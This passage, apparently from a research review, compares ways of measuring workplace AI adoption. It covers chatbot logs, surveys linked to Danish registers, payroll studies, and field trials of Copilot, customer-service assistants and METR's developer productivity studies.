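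Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to analyze data for a research project. In O*NET, that work belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise". A classifier that doesn't know the user is a professor may instead assign the chat to a task about analyzing data to identify trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. The chat then counts toward other occupations.

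Similar catch-all tasks are also the largest in the other logs. Anthropic's largest is designing computer systems or applications, and Microsoft's is gathering information from physical or electronic sources. The survey's largest task is "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", which accounts for almost none of the chats in any log. A manager who uses AI to run a department asks for an email or a budget summary, and the classifier is unlikely to assign such an abstract description based on that text.

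A few large tasks cause most of the disagreement. One task accounts for 50 to 64 percent of the squared differences between the survey and each log, and ten tasks account for at least 87 percent. The rank correlations are higher because they use only the order of the tasks, so one very large share can't dominate them. The survey and the logs agree moderately on which tasks are common, but not on how common they are.

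The survey is also an imperfect standard. Editing makes up only 0.1 percent of the AI use it records because very few workers see editing among their ten activities. When Bick and colleagues earlier showed everyone the same list of basic activities, writing was the most common use of AI, which fits OpenAI's data. The log may be the better source on whether people use AI to write, but problems arise when researchers use the same chats to calculate shares for occupations.

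One remedy is to label widely shared tasks such as editing as generic instead of assigning them to particular occupations, as OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026) does. Researchers can also combine detailed tasks into broader ones, but that helps only partly. With 37 activities instead of 332, the OpenAI log's correlation with the survey rises from 0.11 to 0.54, while Microsoft's rises only to 0.21.

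Some of the disagreement comes from how each company counts. OpenAI classifies individual messages, with the ten preceding messages as context. Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations, but if a conversation fits several activities, Microsoft's researchers divide its weight equally among them. If an auditor sends 12 messages about a report in one conversation, OpenAI counts 12 uses and Anthropic counts one. The dates also differ, as the Anthropic data are from a March 2025 release, more than a year before the last survey wave.

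### Counting chats and counting people

Even with perfect classification, the shares would differ, because a log counts chats and a survey counts people. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as

chats = task's share of work × adoption rate × chats needed each time

Suppose a firm has 100 accountants. Fifty of them write memos, and 20 of those use AI to do it, with two chats a week each. Ten analyze data, and eight of those use AI to do it, with 20 chats a week each.

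| | Writing memos | Analyzing data |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 40% | 80% |
| Share of AI use, counting people | 71% | 29% |
| Share of AI use, counting chats | 20% | 80% |

All three rows are correct. Someone who saw only the chats might conclude that few accountants use AI for memos, when more than twice as many use it for memos as for data. Bick and colleagues converted their survey answers into shares of use, the same measure as in the second row. The conversion accounts for how common each task is and how many people use AI for it, but not for how many chats each person needs. Some of the gap between their survey and the logs would therefore remain even if the classifiers made no mistakes.

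The number of chats also doesn't show how much of people's time a task takes. In a November 2026 Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6 percent of their time on data analysis. Either product's log would overstate that share, and Claude Code's would overstate it far more.

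### Logs with job titles

ChatGPT Enterprise customers often keep employees' job titles in their account records, so Chatterji and colleagues didn't have to guess their occupations from the chats. If an accountant asks for a spreadsheet macro, the message counts as technical work by someone in finance and accounting.

The researchers sorted the titles into broad classes and measured use in the 26th week after each organization adopted the product. At the average organization, engineering and technical staff made up about 11 percent of weekly users, and executives, founders and partners made up 9 percent. Finance and accounting staff and marketing and communications staff each made up about 5 percent. Many users had no usable title. The titles were recorded at only one point in time, so the data miss some promotions and job changes.

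These percentages are not adoption rates, because the researchers didn't know how many people each organization employed in each role. Suppose a firm has 200 weekly ChatGPT users, ten of them in finance and accounting. Those ten could be the whole department, or only a fifth of it if the department employs 50 people. Headcounts by job title would solve this, and many employers could probably supply them from payroll records.

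The job titles are more useful for measuring how much people use AI. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organization, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer. Analysts and marketing staff were also heavy users. These differences are within organizations, so they don't just reflect trainees working at firms where everyone uses AI more.

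Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into 60 task categories of their own instead of O*NET's. In a given week, more than half of users did documentation or technical writing with ChatGPT, and nearly half did technical digital work. The researchers counted both the people who used ChatGPT for each task and the messages they sent about it. Many users did legal, financial and tax tasks, but these accounted for relatively few messages. Industries also differed more when the researchers counted people than when they counted messages. Both measures use the same messages, so the differences between them can't come from different samples or classifiers.

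The customers are far from typical employers. Among public US companies, those that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at other companies. The analysis of job titles also leaves out organizations that were no longer active customers after six months, which probably makes the product look more popular with staff than it is. The log covers only the company workspace, so employees who use a personal ChatGPT account or Claude instead don't appear in it.

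### What logs measure better

Company logs provide data much sooner and more often than surveys. Anthropic can now track use by the hour, while the Real-Time Population Survey runs once a quarter and the Census Bureau took ten months to publish its first answers about AI. Researchers could use logs to detect short-term changes that a quarterly survey would mostly miss, such as a rise in accountants' tasks in the week before a tax deadline or a shift to a new feature within days of its release.

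Logs also record what people did, so they don't depend on memory or on how people interpret "regularly". People can't exaggerate their use to please an employer without sending more messages.

Platform logs can count activity precisely, but that count can be a poor measure of how much people use AI. From June 2025 to March 2026, the amount of text that OpenAI's systems generated for ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew sevenfold. Among organizations that had adopted the product by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. Over roughly the same period, AI users in the Real-Time Population Survey reported no increase, on average, in weekly hours with AI at work. Both could be true, because models can write longer answers without people spending more time using them.

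Outsiders also can't check much of this work, because companies decide which results to release. In part of the enterprise study, OpenAI used only a random sample of its public-company customers to avoid revealing too much about its business. Conversations are private, so independent researchers usually can't reclassify them to see whether they get the same results.

For some questions, researchers can combine logs with surveys. If each use of AI takes about the same number of chats, Bick and colleagues' formula for the economy-wide gain in output becomes

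gain = share of all work that AI assists × average productivity gain, weighted by chat shares

The log supplies the weights, but the share of work that AI assists has to come from a survey that includes people who don't use AI. If AI assists 15 percent of all work and makes that work 20 percent more productive on average, output rises by 3 percent. Replacing the 15 percent with the 45 percent of workers who use AI for their jobs would triple the estimate to 9 percent, because it would assume that those workers use AI for everything they do.

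## Administrative records linked to surveys

Tax, payroll and employment records cover almost every employee, including people who never use AI, and list each one's employer, pay and often hours. But unlike platform logs, they normally contain nothing about AI. An accounting firm files the same payroll return whether or not its auditors use a chatbot to draft reports. Researchers can measure adoption with these records only by joining them to another source, such as a survey or an employer's software accounts.

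In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers to records of their pay and hours. They worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistical agency, and asked about AI chatbots in late 2024. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports on 18,000 workers from a first round they ran a year earlier.

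### Choosing workers from a register

Denmark's employment register has listed every employee's job each month since 2008, with earnings, hours, occupation and employer. Because the register includes occupation, Humlum and Vestergaard could select accountants directly from it instead of screening survey panel members to find them.

They chose 11 occupations, ranging from teachers and office clerks to accountants and software developers. Each had at least one O*NET task that AI could speed up, according to the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Each also had clear occupation codes and enough workers to study.

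In 2024 the economists sent 115,000 invitations, aiming for about 10,450 per occupation. If an occupation had fewer workers than that, they invited every worker in it and divided the leftover invitations among the other occupations. Otherwise they picked workplaces at random and invited everyone there who had the relevant job. At the largest workplaces they sampled individual workers instead, so a few big employers wouldn't dominate the sample.

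The economists invited coworkers together so that they could check one accountant's description of the firm's AI policy against another's. This also made the estimates somewhat less precise, because people who work together tend to use the same tools.

Statistics Denmark sent the invitations to the digital mailbox that every Dane has. The questionnaire took about ten minutes, and everyone who finished it entered a prize draw.

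| Stage, 2024 round | Workers | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 115,000 | 100% |
| Responded | 30,411 | 26.4% |
| Still worked in one of the 11 occupations | 26,925 | 23.4% |
| Completed the questionnaire | 25,241 | 21.9% |
| Had answers that matched the registers | 24,796 | 21.6% |

About 22 percent of the people invited completed the questionnaire. The Census Bureau expected 10 percent to respond in March 2026, and Pew's cumulative response rate was 3 percent.

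### The people who didn't answer

Most surveys have little information about people who don't respond. Danish registers contain the age, sex, earnings, wealth and work experience of everyone invited to take the survey, so the economists could compare those who responded with those who didn't.

Women were 56 percent of both the people invited and the people who completed the questionnaire, and average earnings differed by only about 3 percent. Age differed more, averaging 46.1 years among those who completed it, which implies about 42 among those who didn't. Those who completed it also had more experience in their occupations.

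In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that, within an occupation, chatbot use was 6 percentage points lower for every ten additional years of age and 4 points lower for every ten additional years of experience. Applied to the differences in age and experience between the people invited and those who answered, these estimates suggest that the survey understates use by about two points.

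Registers can't show whether people who don't answer surveys are also less likely to use chatbots. To test for this, the economists randomly varied the prize for completing the questionnaire, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The completion rate was 20 percent with the smallest prize and 23 percent with the largest. If reluctant workers use AI less, respondents offered larger prizes should report lower use on average, because more of them are reluctant workers.

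Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that answers didn't differ systematically between the groups, which seems slightly too confident. In 2024, use for work was about two points lower in the groups with the two largest prizes, and differences as large as those among the four groups would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. They ran eight such tests for that round, so one result like this isn't very surprising, but it is weak evidence of a bias toward overstating use rather than understating it.

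The registers also list some workers under the wrong occupation. Workers' own descriptions of their occupations matched the register 87 percent of the time. The rate was 100 percent for teachers, 86 percent for accountants and 69 percent for marketing professionals. Some people had changed jobs since the last register update, and firms often don't update an employee's occupation code after a move to a new role.

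### Use in the 11 occupations

By late 2024, 60 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for work at least once, including some who had since stopped. About 39 percent used one at least monthly, 29 percent at least weekly and 13 percent daily.

The rate rises to 64 percent if each occupation gets equal weight. Office clerks and teachers made up nearly half of the respondents, and as a group they apparently used chatbots less than the others did.

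Marketing professionals and software developers reported the most use. The table shows how intensively people in each occupation used chatbots, counting only those who had used one for work. "Encouraged" means the worker's employer encouraged chatbot use.

| Occupation | Respondents | Workdays with chatbot use, encouraged | Workdays with chatbot use, not encouraged | Working hours saved, all users |
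|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2,799 | 57% | 38% | 5.6% |
| Marketing professionals | 1,781 | 52% | 39% | 6.1% |
| Customer support | 631 | 44% | 24% | 3.0% |
| IT support | 1,470 | 41% | 28% | 3.5% |
| HR professionals | 849 | 41% | 24% | 3.5% |
| Journalists | 325 | 37% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Legal professionals | 2,106 | 34% | 17% | 2.6% |
| Office clerks | 6,488 | 31% | 18% | 2.2% |
| Financial advisors | 1,243 | 29% | 18% | 1.9% |
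| Accountants | 2,793 | 28% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Teachers | 6,440 | 14% | 9% | 0.7% |

The last three columns are rough because workers chose from broad categories. The economists counted "weekly" as one workday in five, for example, and "more than an hour" saved per day as 90 minutes.

The design's main strength is its large number of respondents. If the 2,793 accountants were a simple random sample, the margin of error for their adoption rate would be about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 points for four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey. Even for the 325 Danish journalists, it would be about 5 points. The true margins are somewhat wider because many respondents work together.

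### Employers, men and women

In late 2024, 43 percent of these workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent said it was allowed but not encouraged, and 6 percent said it was banned. The firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so otherwise similar firms chose quite different policies.

Among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training, 41 percent had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily. Those shares were 76 and 18 percent with encouragement alone, and 93 and 28 percent with encouragement, a company chatbot and training. The economists adjusted these rates for occupation, age, sex and experience.

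Humlum and Vestergaard also compared men and women in the same occupation. Without encouragement, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men to have used a chatbot for work. With encouragement, the gap was 5 points. Bans were associated with far lower use overall, but about 80 percent of the usual gap remained.

The gap between men and women in ever having used a chatbot was smaller under encouragement, but encouragement alone may have widened the gap in daily use. The Census Bureau's March 2026 survey also found that American men and women differed most in daily use.

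This evidence doesn't prove that encouragement causes use, because keen users may be more likely to notice or remember that their employer approves of chatbots. To reduce this problem, the economists used coworkers' reports to measure each employer's policy. The estimated effect of encouragement on ever using a chatbot then rose from 36 to 73 percentage points.

An effect of 73 points is hard to believe because, with about 42 percent of workers encouraged and 60 percent using chatbots overall, it would imply that virtually every encouraged worker uses one. The directly estimated rate is 83 percent. Workplaces that encourage chatbots probably differ from others in ways that also raise use. Still, the result makes it unlikely that faulty memory explains the whole link between encouragement and use.

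### Earnings and hours

Linking the answers to the employment register let the economists see what each respondent earned before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release, so a survey that asked about pay only once might wrongly suggest that chatbots caused them.

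Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much pay changed in each group. Suppose users earned 40,000 kroner a month in November 2022 and non-users earned 38,000, and that by December 2024 users earned 44,000 and non-users 41,800. Users still earned more, but pay rose by 10 percent in both groups, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. The method assumes that pay in the two groups would have risen at the same rate without chatbots.

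The estimates are close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the 95 percent confidence intervals rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 percent. These intervals account for users' pay already growing slightly faster. The month-by-month estimates for earnings, which don't account for this, rule out effects larger than 3 percent. The 2025 version of the paper gave a tighter limit of 1 percent, but its pay records ended in June 2024, while the 2026 version's run to December 2024.

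A limit of 2 percent is informative because users said that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working hours. If those reports are right, the average user's pay didn't rise in proportion to the time saved. The intervals for single occupations are much wider, and none of the 11 estimates is statistically significant.

The economists also found no effect on earnings among daily users or people who had adopted ChatGPT by the 2023 round. These checks matter because the main comparison counts anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work. An accountant who first tried one in October 2024 counts as a user for the whole two years, which would make any real effect look smaller.

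The method would miss an effect that changed everyone's pay equally. If chatbots held down raises for all accountants, users and non-users would lose the same amount and the estimate would still be zero. Among respondents, 97.7 percent of users and 99.5 percent of non-users said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings, but this is only mildly reassuring because an accountant can't easily tell why her raise was small.

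Registers also don't record changes within a job. Of the users who saved time, 85 percent said they spent it on other tasks. If an auditor finishes a report an hour early and starts another, her hours and pay stay the same, so her register entry doesn't change.

The registers did show a difference in occupational mobility. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the amount of work people did in their latest occupation rose more among chatbot users than among non-users, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. Chatbots may help people move into new occupations, or people who have just moved may find chatbots especially useful. The registers record when each person moved, but the survey didn't record when each person started using a chatbot, so the data can't show which came first.

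### Eleven occupations or the whole workforce

The Danish survey can't produce a national adoption rate because it covers only 11 occupations, which account for about 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark. If these occupations also contain 20 percent of workers, and 60 percent of those workers have used a chatbot, the national rate could be anywhere from 12 percent, if nobody in any other occupation has used one, to 92 percent, if everybody has. The 60 percent can't serve as a national estimate either, because the economists chose these occupations for their exposure to AI.

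Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026) linked administrative records to a 2024 survey of workers in Germany that, unlike the Danish survey, used a representative sample. Such a sample includes bus drivers and nurses as well as accountants, so it can support a national rate, but it has far fewer people in each occupation. If accountants are 1 percent of workers, a representative survey would need about 280,000 respondents to include as many accountants as the Danish survey did.

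Good data on 11 occupations are more useful than poor data on several hundred for comparing AI use among accountants and lawyers, or for seeing whether accountants who use AI earn more than those who don't. Researchers need a representative sample to estimate how much AI affects the whole economy, because that estimate must account for workers who don't use AI at all.

Arntz and colleagues (2026), also studying Germany, used linked employer–employee data, which connect each worker's record to information about the firm. If accountants at large firms use AI more than those at small firms, the reason may be that large firms provide better tools, or that they hire people who would use AI anywhere. With several workers from each firm, a researcher can compare accountants who have the same employer and tools. In a survey of unrelated individuals, most respondents have no coworkers in the sample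 to compare them with.

The Danish data also connect workers to their employers, but the information about AI policies comes from the workers. About 18 percent of them didn't know what their employer's policy was. An employer survey would fill that gap, although managers may know little about what staff do with chatbots on their own.

### Payroll studies that don't observe use

Some of the most widely discussed research on AI and jobs has no data on who uses AI. For example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found that employment had fallen sharply since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high exposure to AI.

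Payroll records give researchers samples large enough to follow one age group within an occupation from month to month. But payroll software doesn't record AI use, so researchers have to rely on exposure scores, which explain only about half of the differences in AI use between occupations and none of the differences between people in the same occupation.

Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 young accountants, and only the first uses AI. A year later the two firms together employ 180. The first firm may have cut all 20 jobs because of AI, or the second may have cut them after losing a client. The combined payroll total and the exposure score are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one happened.

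A payroll study can show that young people's employment fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It can't show that the losses happened at firms that use AI, or that workers who use AI fared better or worse than those who don't. It also can't measure the adoption rate. Errors in occupation codes also give some workers the wrong exposure score.

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbot adoption in workplaces could explain the American pattern. In Danish registers they found similar declines for workers aged 22 to 25 in several exposed occupations, including software development and legal work. They compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. The share of young workers changed by about the same amount in both, and the confidence interval rules out a difference larger than a third of a percentage point.

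They used this limit to work out how much of the decline encouragement could explain. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots. If the share of young workers had fallen by an extra 0.33 points at each of them, the overall share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so encouragement could account for less than a quarter of it.

This is good evidence that employers encouraging chatbot use did not drive the decline in Denmark up to the end of 2024, but it is weaker evidence about AI as a whole. Nearly half of workers without encouragement had also used chatbots, so the comparison is between more and less use. Firms may also have stopped hiring graduates because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility, along with changes in the wider economy.

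### Consent, access and delay

The Danish invitation letter told people that taking part was voluntary and that researchers would use their answers only for statistical and scientific purposes. Neither the letter nor the questionnaire asked separately for permission to link the answers to registers. Statistics Denmark had drawn the sample using identification numbers, and the economists could match 98 percent of completed questionnaires to the registers.

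Asking respondents for permission to link their records would add a second stage of nonresponse. If 22 percent of the people invited complete a survey and 80 percent of those agree to linkage, the linked sample contains about 18 percent of those invited. Refusals would also bias the results if people who worry about privacy are less willing both to share their records and to type their work into a chatbot. Researchers can check for part of this bias because they have survey answers from the people who refuse. If AI use is 50 percent among those who agree and 35 percent among those who refuse, the linked sample overstates AI use among survey respondents.

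Linked records are unsafe to publish even with names removed. If a file lists each worker's occupation, workplace and monthly pay since 2008, anyone who knows a few of those facts about a person could identify their record. Researchers therefore usually need an agency's approval to use such data, whereas anyone can download the Census Bureau's public-use file and check the results. Humlum and Vestergaard relied on a partnership with Statistics Denmark, which also ran the survey.

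Linking also takes time. The economists ran their second survey round in November and December 2024, and in March 2026 they published the version with pay records through the end of 2024. Some registers lag further behind, and the data on firms' finances stopped at 2022. AI use at work has grown a great deal in the United States since late 2024, so the Danish adoption rates from that time are probably well out of date. The earnings results cover the first two years of chatbots, when fewer than one in seven of these workers used one every day.

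## Field experiments and what they say about use

Chatbot users in the Danish registers already earned more than other workers before ChatGPT came out. A field experiment avoids such differences between groups by assigning an AI tool at random. Researchers can then see from software records who uses the tool, how often, and what changes in their work.

Laboratory experiments also assign tools at random, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) says they isolate how a tool works. But researchers often tell participants to use the tool, so these experiments can't show whether people would use it in their jobs.

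### Being offered a tool and using it

Suppose a firm has 200 auditors and gives 100 of them, chosen by lottery, access to an AI writing tool. Only 40 of the 100 use it, and it saves each of those 40 two hours a week on reports.

| Auditors | Share of each group | Weekly hours on reports, lottery losers | Weekly hours on reports, lottery winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool if they had it | 40% | 13 | 11 |
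| Would ignore it | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| Average | | 10 | 9.2 |

Winners average 0.8 hours less than losers. This is the effect of the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. To get the effect of use, researchers assume that the offer changes nothing for people who ignore the tool, so the whole saving must come from the people who use it:

effect of use = effect of offer / (share of winners who use it − share of losers who use it)

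The effect here is 0.8 / 0.4, or two hours. If 10 percent of the losers had obtained the tool anyway, the same 0.8 hours would imply an effect of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 hours.

Among the winners, the auditors with the most reports to write were the ones who chose to use the tool. Comparing users with non-users would therefore give the wrong answer. Users spend 11 hours a week on reports and non-users eight, so the tool would seem to slow people down.

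A firm deciding whether to buy the tool for everyone needs to know the effect of offering it, because some staff won't use it. Bick and colleagues' formula for the economy-wide gain already multiplies by the adoption rate, so it requires the effect of using the tool. Putting in the effect of the offer would adjust for non-users twice.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 firms

The broadest of these trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of its four authors work for Microsoft.

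Each firm could buy at most 300 licenses at the time and agreed to give out at least 50 of them by lottery. It entered at least two workers in the lottery for each of those licenses. Most firms kept to the random assignment for about six months, though five left early and two others signed up but never held the lottery. Microsoft's software recorded when people read email, joined meetings and edited documents, but the researchers couldn't see the content.

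About 90 percent of the workers with a license used Copilot at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55 percent when the licenses arrived and settled at around 37 percent in the last two months. Only 1.6 percent used it every week.

These workers had Copilot for free, inside programs they already used, so lack of access does not explain the low weekly rate. In a national survey, it might. But the records covered only Copilot, so a worker who used ChatGPT instead would look like a non-user.

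Use also varied widely between employers. The average worker with a Copilot license used it in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another. The employer explained 26 percent of the variation in individual use, compared with 12 percent for people's earlier work habits and less than 5 percent for industry. Training and management may account for much of the difference between employers, but the researchers couldn't observe either.

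The table shows the main effects. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and an asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of a license | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours* | −3.6 hours* |
| Email outside working hours per week | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours* | −0.8 hours* |
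| Email conversations replied to per week | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Time from starting to finishing a document | 187 hours | −5 hours | −10 hours |
| The same, for documents with several authors | 288 hours | −42 hours* | −73 hours* |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

The two email effects imply that receiving a license raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 / 3.6). The 3.6-hour estimate may be too high because the calculation treats someone who used Copilot in 40 percent of weeks as a non-user and attributes any time she saved to the regular users. If everyone who ever used Copilot counted as a user, the estimated effect of use would be about 1.5 hours.

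The saving also depends on how the researchers define time on email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on 56 of the firms, counted only the time people spent reading messages, which averaged 2.8 hours a week. Having a license cut that by 12 minutes, and using Copilot cut it by 31 minutes. The later paper measures sessions, which end when someone goes 15 minutes without opening another email. If Marta reads a message at 9:00, checks a ledger and opens another message at 9:12, the time in between can count as email. Checking email in fewer bursts would therefore reduce the measured time even if she read for just as long.

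Copilot users saved some time on email, since they replied to about as many conversations as before. But neither paper measures total working hours or the quality of the work, so the 3.6 hours can't be taken as time off the working week.

The evidence on documents weakened as the trial grew. In the earlier report, Copilot users finished documents 12 percent faster. In the later paper, which covers more firms and includes only regular users of Word, the estimate is 5 percent and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only documents with several authors show a clear gain, of about 25 percent.

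People used Copilot most in meetings, yet the time they spent in meetings didn't change. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change how she handles email on her own but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Their explanation is plausible, and the median participant had only one close coworker with a license, but the effects didn't differ clearly between workers with many licensed coworkers and those with few.

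### Customer service and software development

Earlier workplace studies covered single occupations. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software firm, where an AI assistant suggested replies during chats. Workers with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved about 30 percent more. The firm introduced the assistant in stages, not at random, so the result relies on comparing workers who got it earlier with those who got it later.

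A newer trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba did use random assignment. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer service workers, all with less than a year in the job, over four weeks in January and February 2024. Of the 2,895 with access to the AI assistant, 82 percent used it at least once, but they used its suggestions in only 21.5 percent of chats.

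Software records can also miss AI use. Alibaba's system counted a chat as AI use only if the worker sent a suggestion, with or without edits. A worker who read the suggestion and then typed her own reply counted as not using AI, although the suggestion may have helped her.

Access to AI cut the time workers needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 percent. Using AI in every chat rather than in none cut it by an estimated 27.6 percent, though only 6.2 percent of the workers with access used it that much. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

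Ratings fell among the workers who were rated highest before the trial, and highly rated workers also tended to use the assistant less. The effect of use therefore applies only to workers who took up the assistant when they had the chance. Those who didn't may have had good reason not to use it.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot among software developers. They ran at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer between 2022 and 2024, according to their registry entry (2024). Across 4,867 developers, those using the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 percent.

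Two of the trials show how much take-up depends on the way an employer offers a tool. Microsoft sent developers an email, and 44 percent had adopted the assistant after 29 weeks. Accenture provided training and had managers encourage their staff, and about 62 percent had adopted it after 21 weeks.

| Trial | Take-up | Effect of offer on completed tasks | Effect of use on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
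| Microsoft, first 29 weeks | 44% by the end | +3.9% | +22.2% |
| Accenture, first 21 weeks | 62% by the end | +9.4% | +18.7% |

None of these four effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. The Microsoft row also shows why final take-up can't be used directly in the formula. Dividing 3.9 by the final take-up of 0.44 gives about 9 percent instead of 22, because many developers adopted the assistant late and the share using it was much lower for most of the 29 weeks.

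Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs removed 42 percent of the participating developers. That trial estimated a 39 percent decrease in completed tasks, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell us much. Cui and colleagues report it in an appendix and exclude it from their 26 percent estimate.

### Do workers know how much time AI saves them?

Surveys in several countries, including the Census Bureau's, ask workers how much time AI saves them. The best-known check on such answers is a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI.

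Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up. METR puts their average error at about 40 percentage points, so they thought AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth.

An error that large would matter a great deal in a national survey. Suppose a worker spends five hours of a 40-hour week on tasks she does with AI, roughly the average for American users in early 2026. If she thinks AI cut the time by 20 percent, she believes the tasks would otherwise have taken 6.25 hours, so she reports saving 1.25 hours, or 3 percent of her week, the same share the average Danish user reported. But if the tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, they would have taken only 4.2 hours without it, and she lost about 50 minutes.

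The 16 programmers lost time, but they were experts working on familiar code, where AI had relatively little to add. Their result doesn't show that workers in general are losing time. Customer service workers and Copilot users measurably saved time on some of their work. Reported savings are probably too high on average, but correcting them based on 16 programmers would be little better than guessing.

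METR (2026) knows of no other study that has collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported gains in programming and the lowest measured ones. It compares a self-study at Anthropic with METR's trial and attributes the gap entirely to how the gains were measured. That conclusion is too strong, because the studies also covered different programmers and work.

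Such results can go out of date quickly. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten were now an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and the new recruits 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed many of the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

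In early 2026 METR also surveyed a non-random sample of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. If so, people's answers about AI's benefits depend partly on what they have read about it.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found in a representative survey of Korean workers that 51.8 percent used generative AI for work and that it reduced working time by 3.8 percent, though workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. They conclude that people mostly take the saved time as leisure on the job. But errors in the reported savings could produce the same pattern, since random guesses about time wouldn't correlate with output either.

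### Do workers know how much they use AI?

People can recall whether they used AI last week more easily than they can estimate how long the work would have taken without it. The error in METR's first trial is therefore more reason to doubt reported time savings than adoption rates. The available studies of reported use are only loosely related to surveys of workers.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks that took less than five minutes, such as simple arithmetic. One group said they would use AI for 33 percent of the tasks, but another group, with a chatbot available, used it for 47 percent. People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but the measured saving was under eight seconds. In the third experiment, people who had just used AI were more likely to choose it again and to think it was faster, so a little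 experience didn't correct their overestimate of the time it saved.

If workers underestimate their past use in the same way, surveys will understate adoption. But Yu and colleagues compared predictions with the behavior of different people, while surveys ask people to recall their own. The study's participants also had a chatbot in front of them, which many workers don't.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares reported and actual use more directly. Participants described how they used chatbots and then donated their chat histories. Many said they used a chatbot to help them deliberate, which ranked second in their answers but second to last in their chats. Having it make a decision for them ranked third in their answers and first in their chats. The study is about personal questions, and people may not like to admit that they let a chatbot decide those. An accountant has less reason to be embarrassed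 about using AI for a spreadsheet, but she may still misjudge which tasks she uses it for most.

A better test would be to ask workers in a trial like Microsoft's the Census Bureau's questions and compare their answers with the software records. *Dear Diary* (2024) came close to this design. It surveyed more than 200 engineers at one company, gave some of them GitHub Copilot for three weeks and recorded their activity. But its survey mainly covered their beliefs about AI tools and about themselves as engineers.

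### Why a trial can't give a national adoption rate

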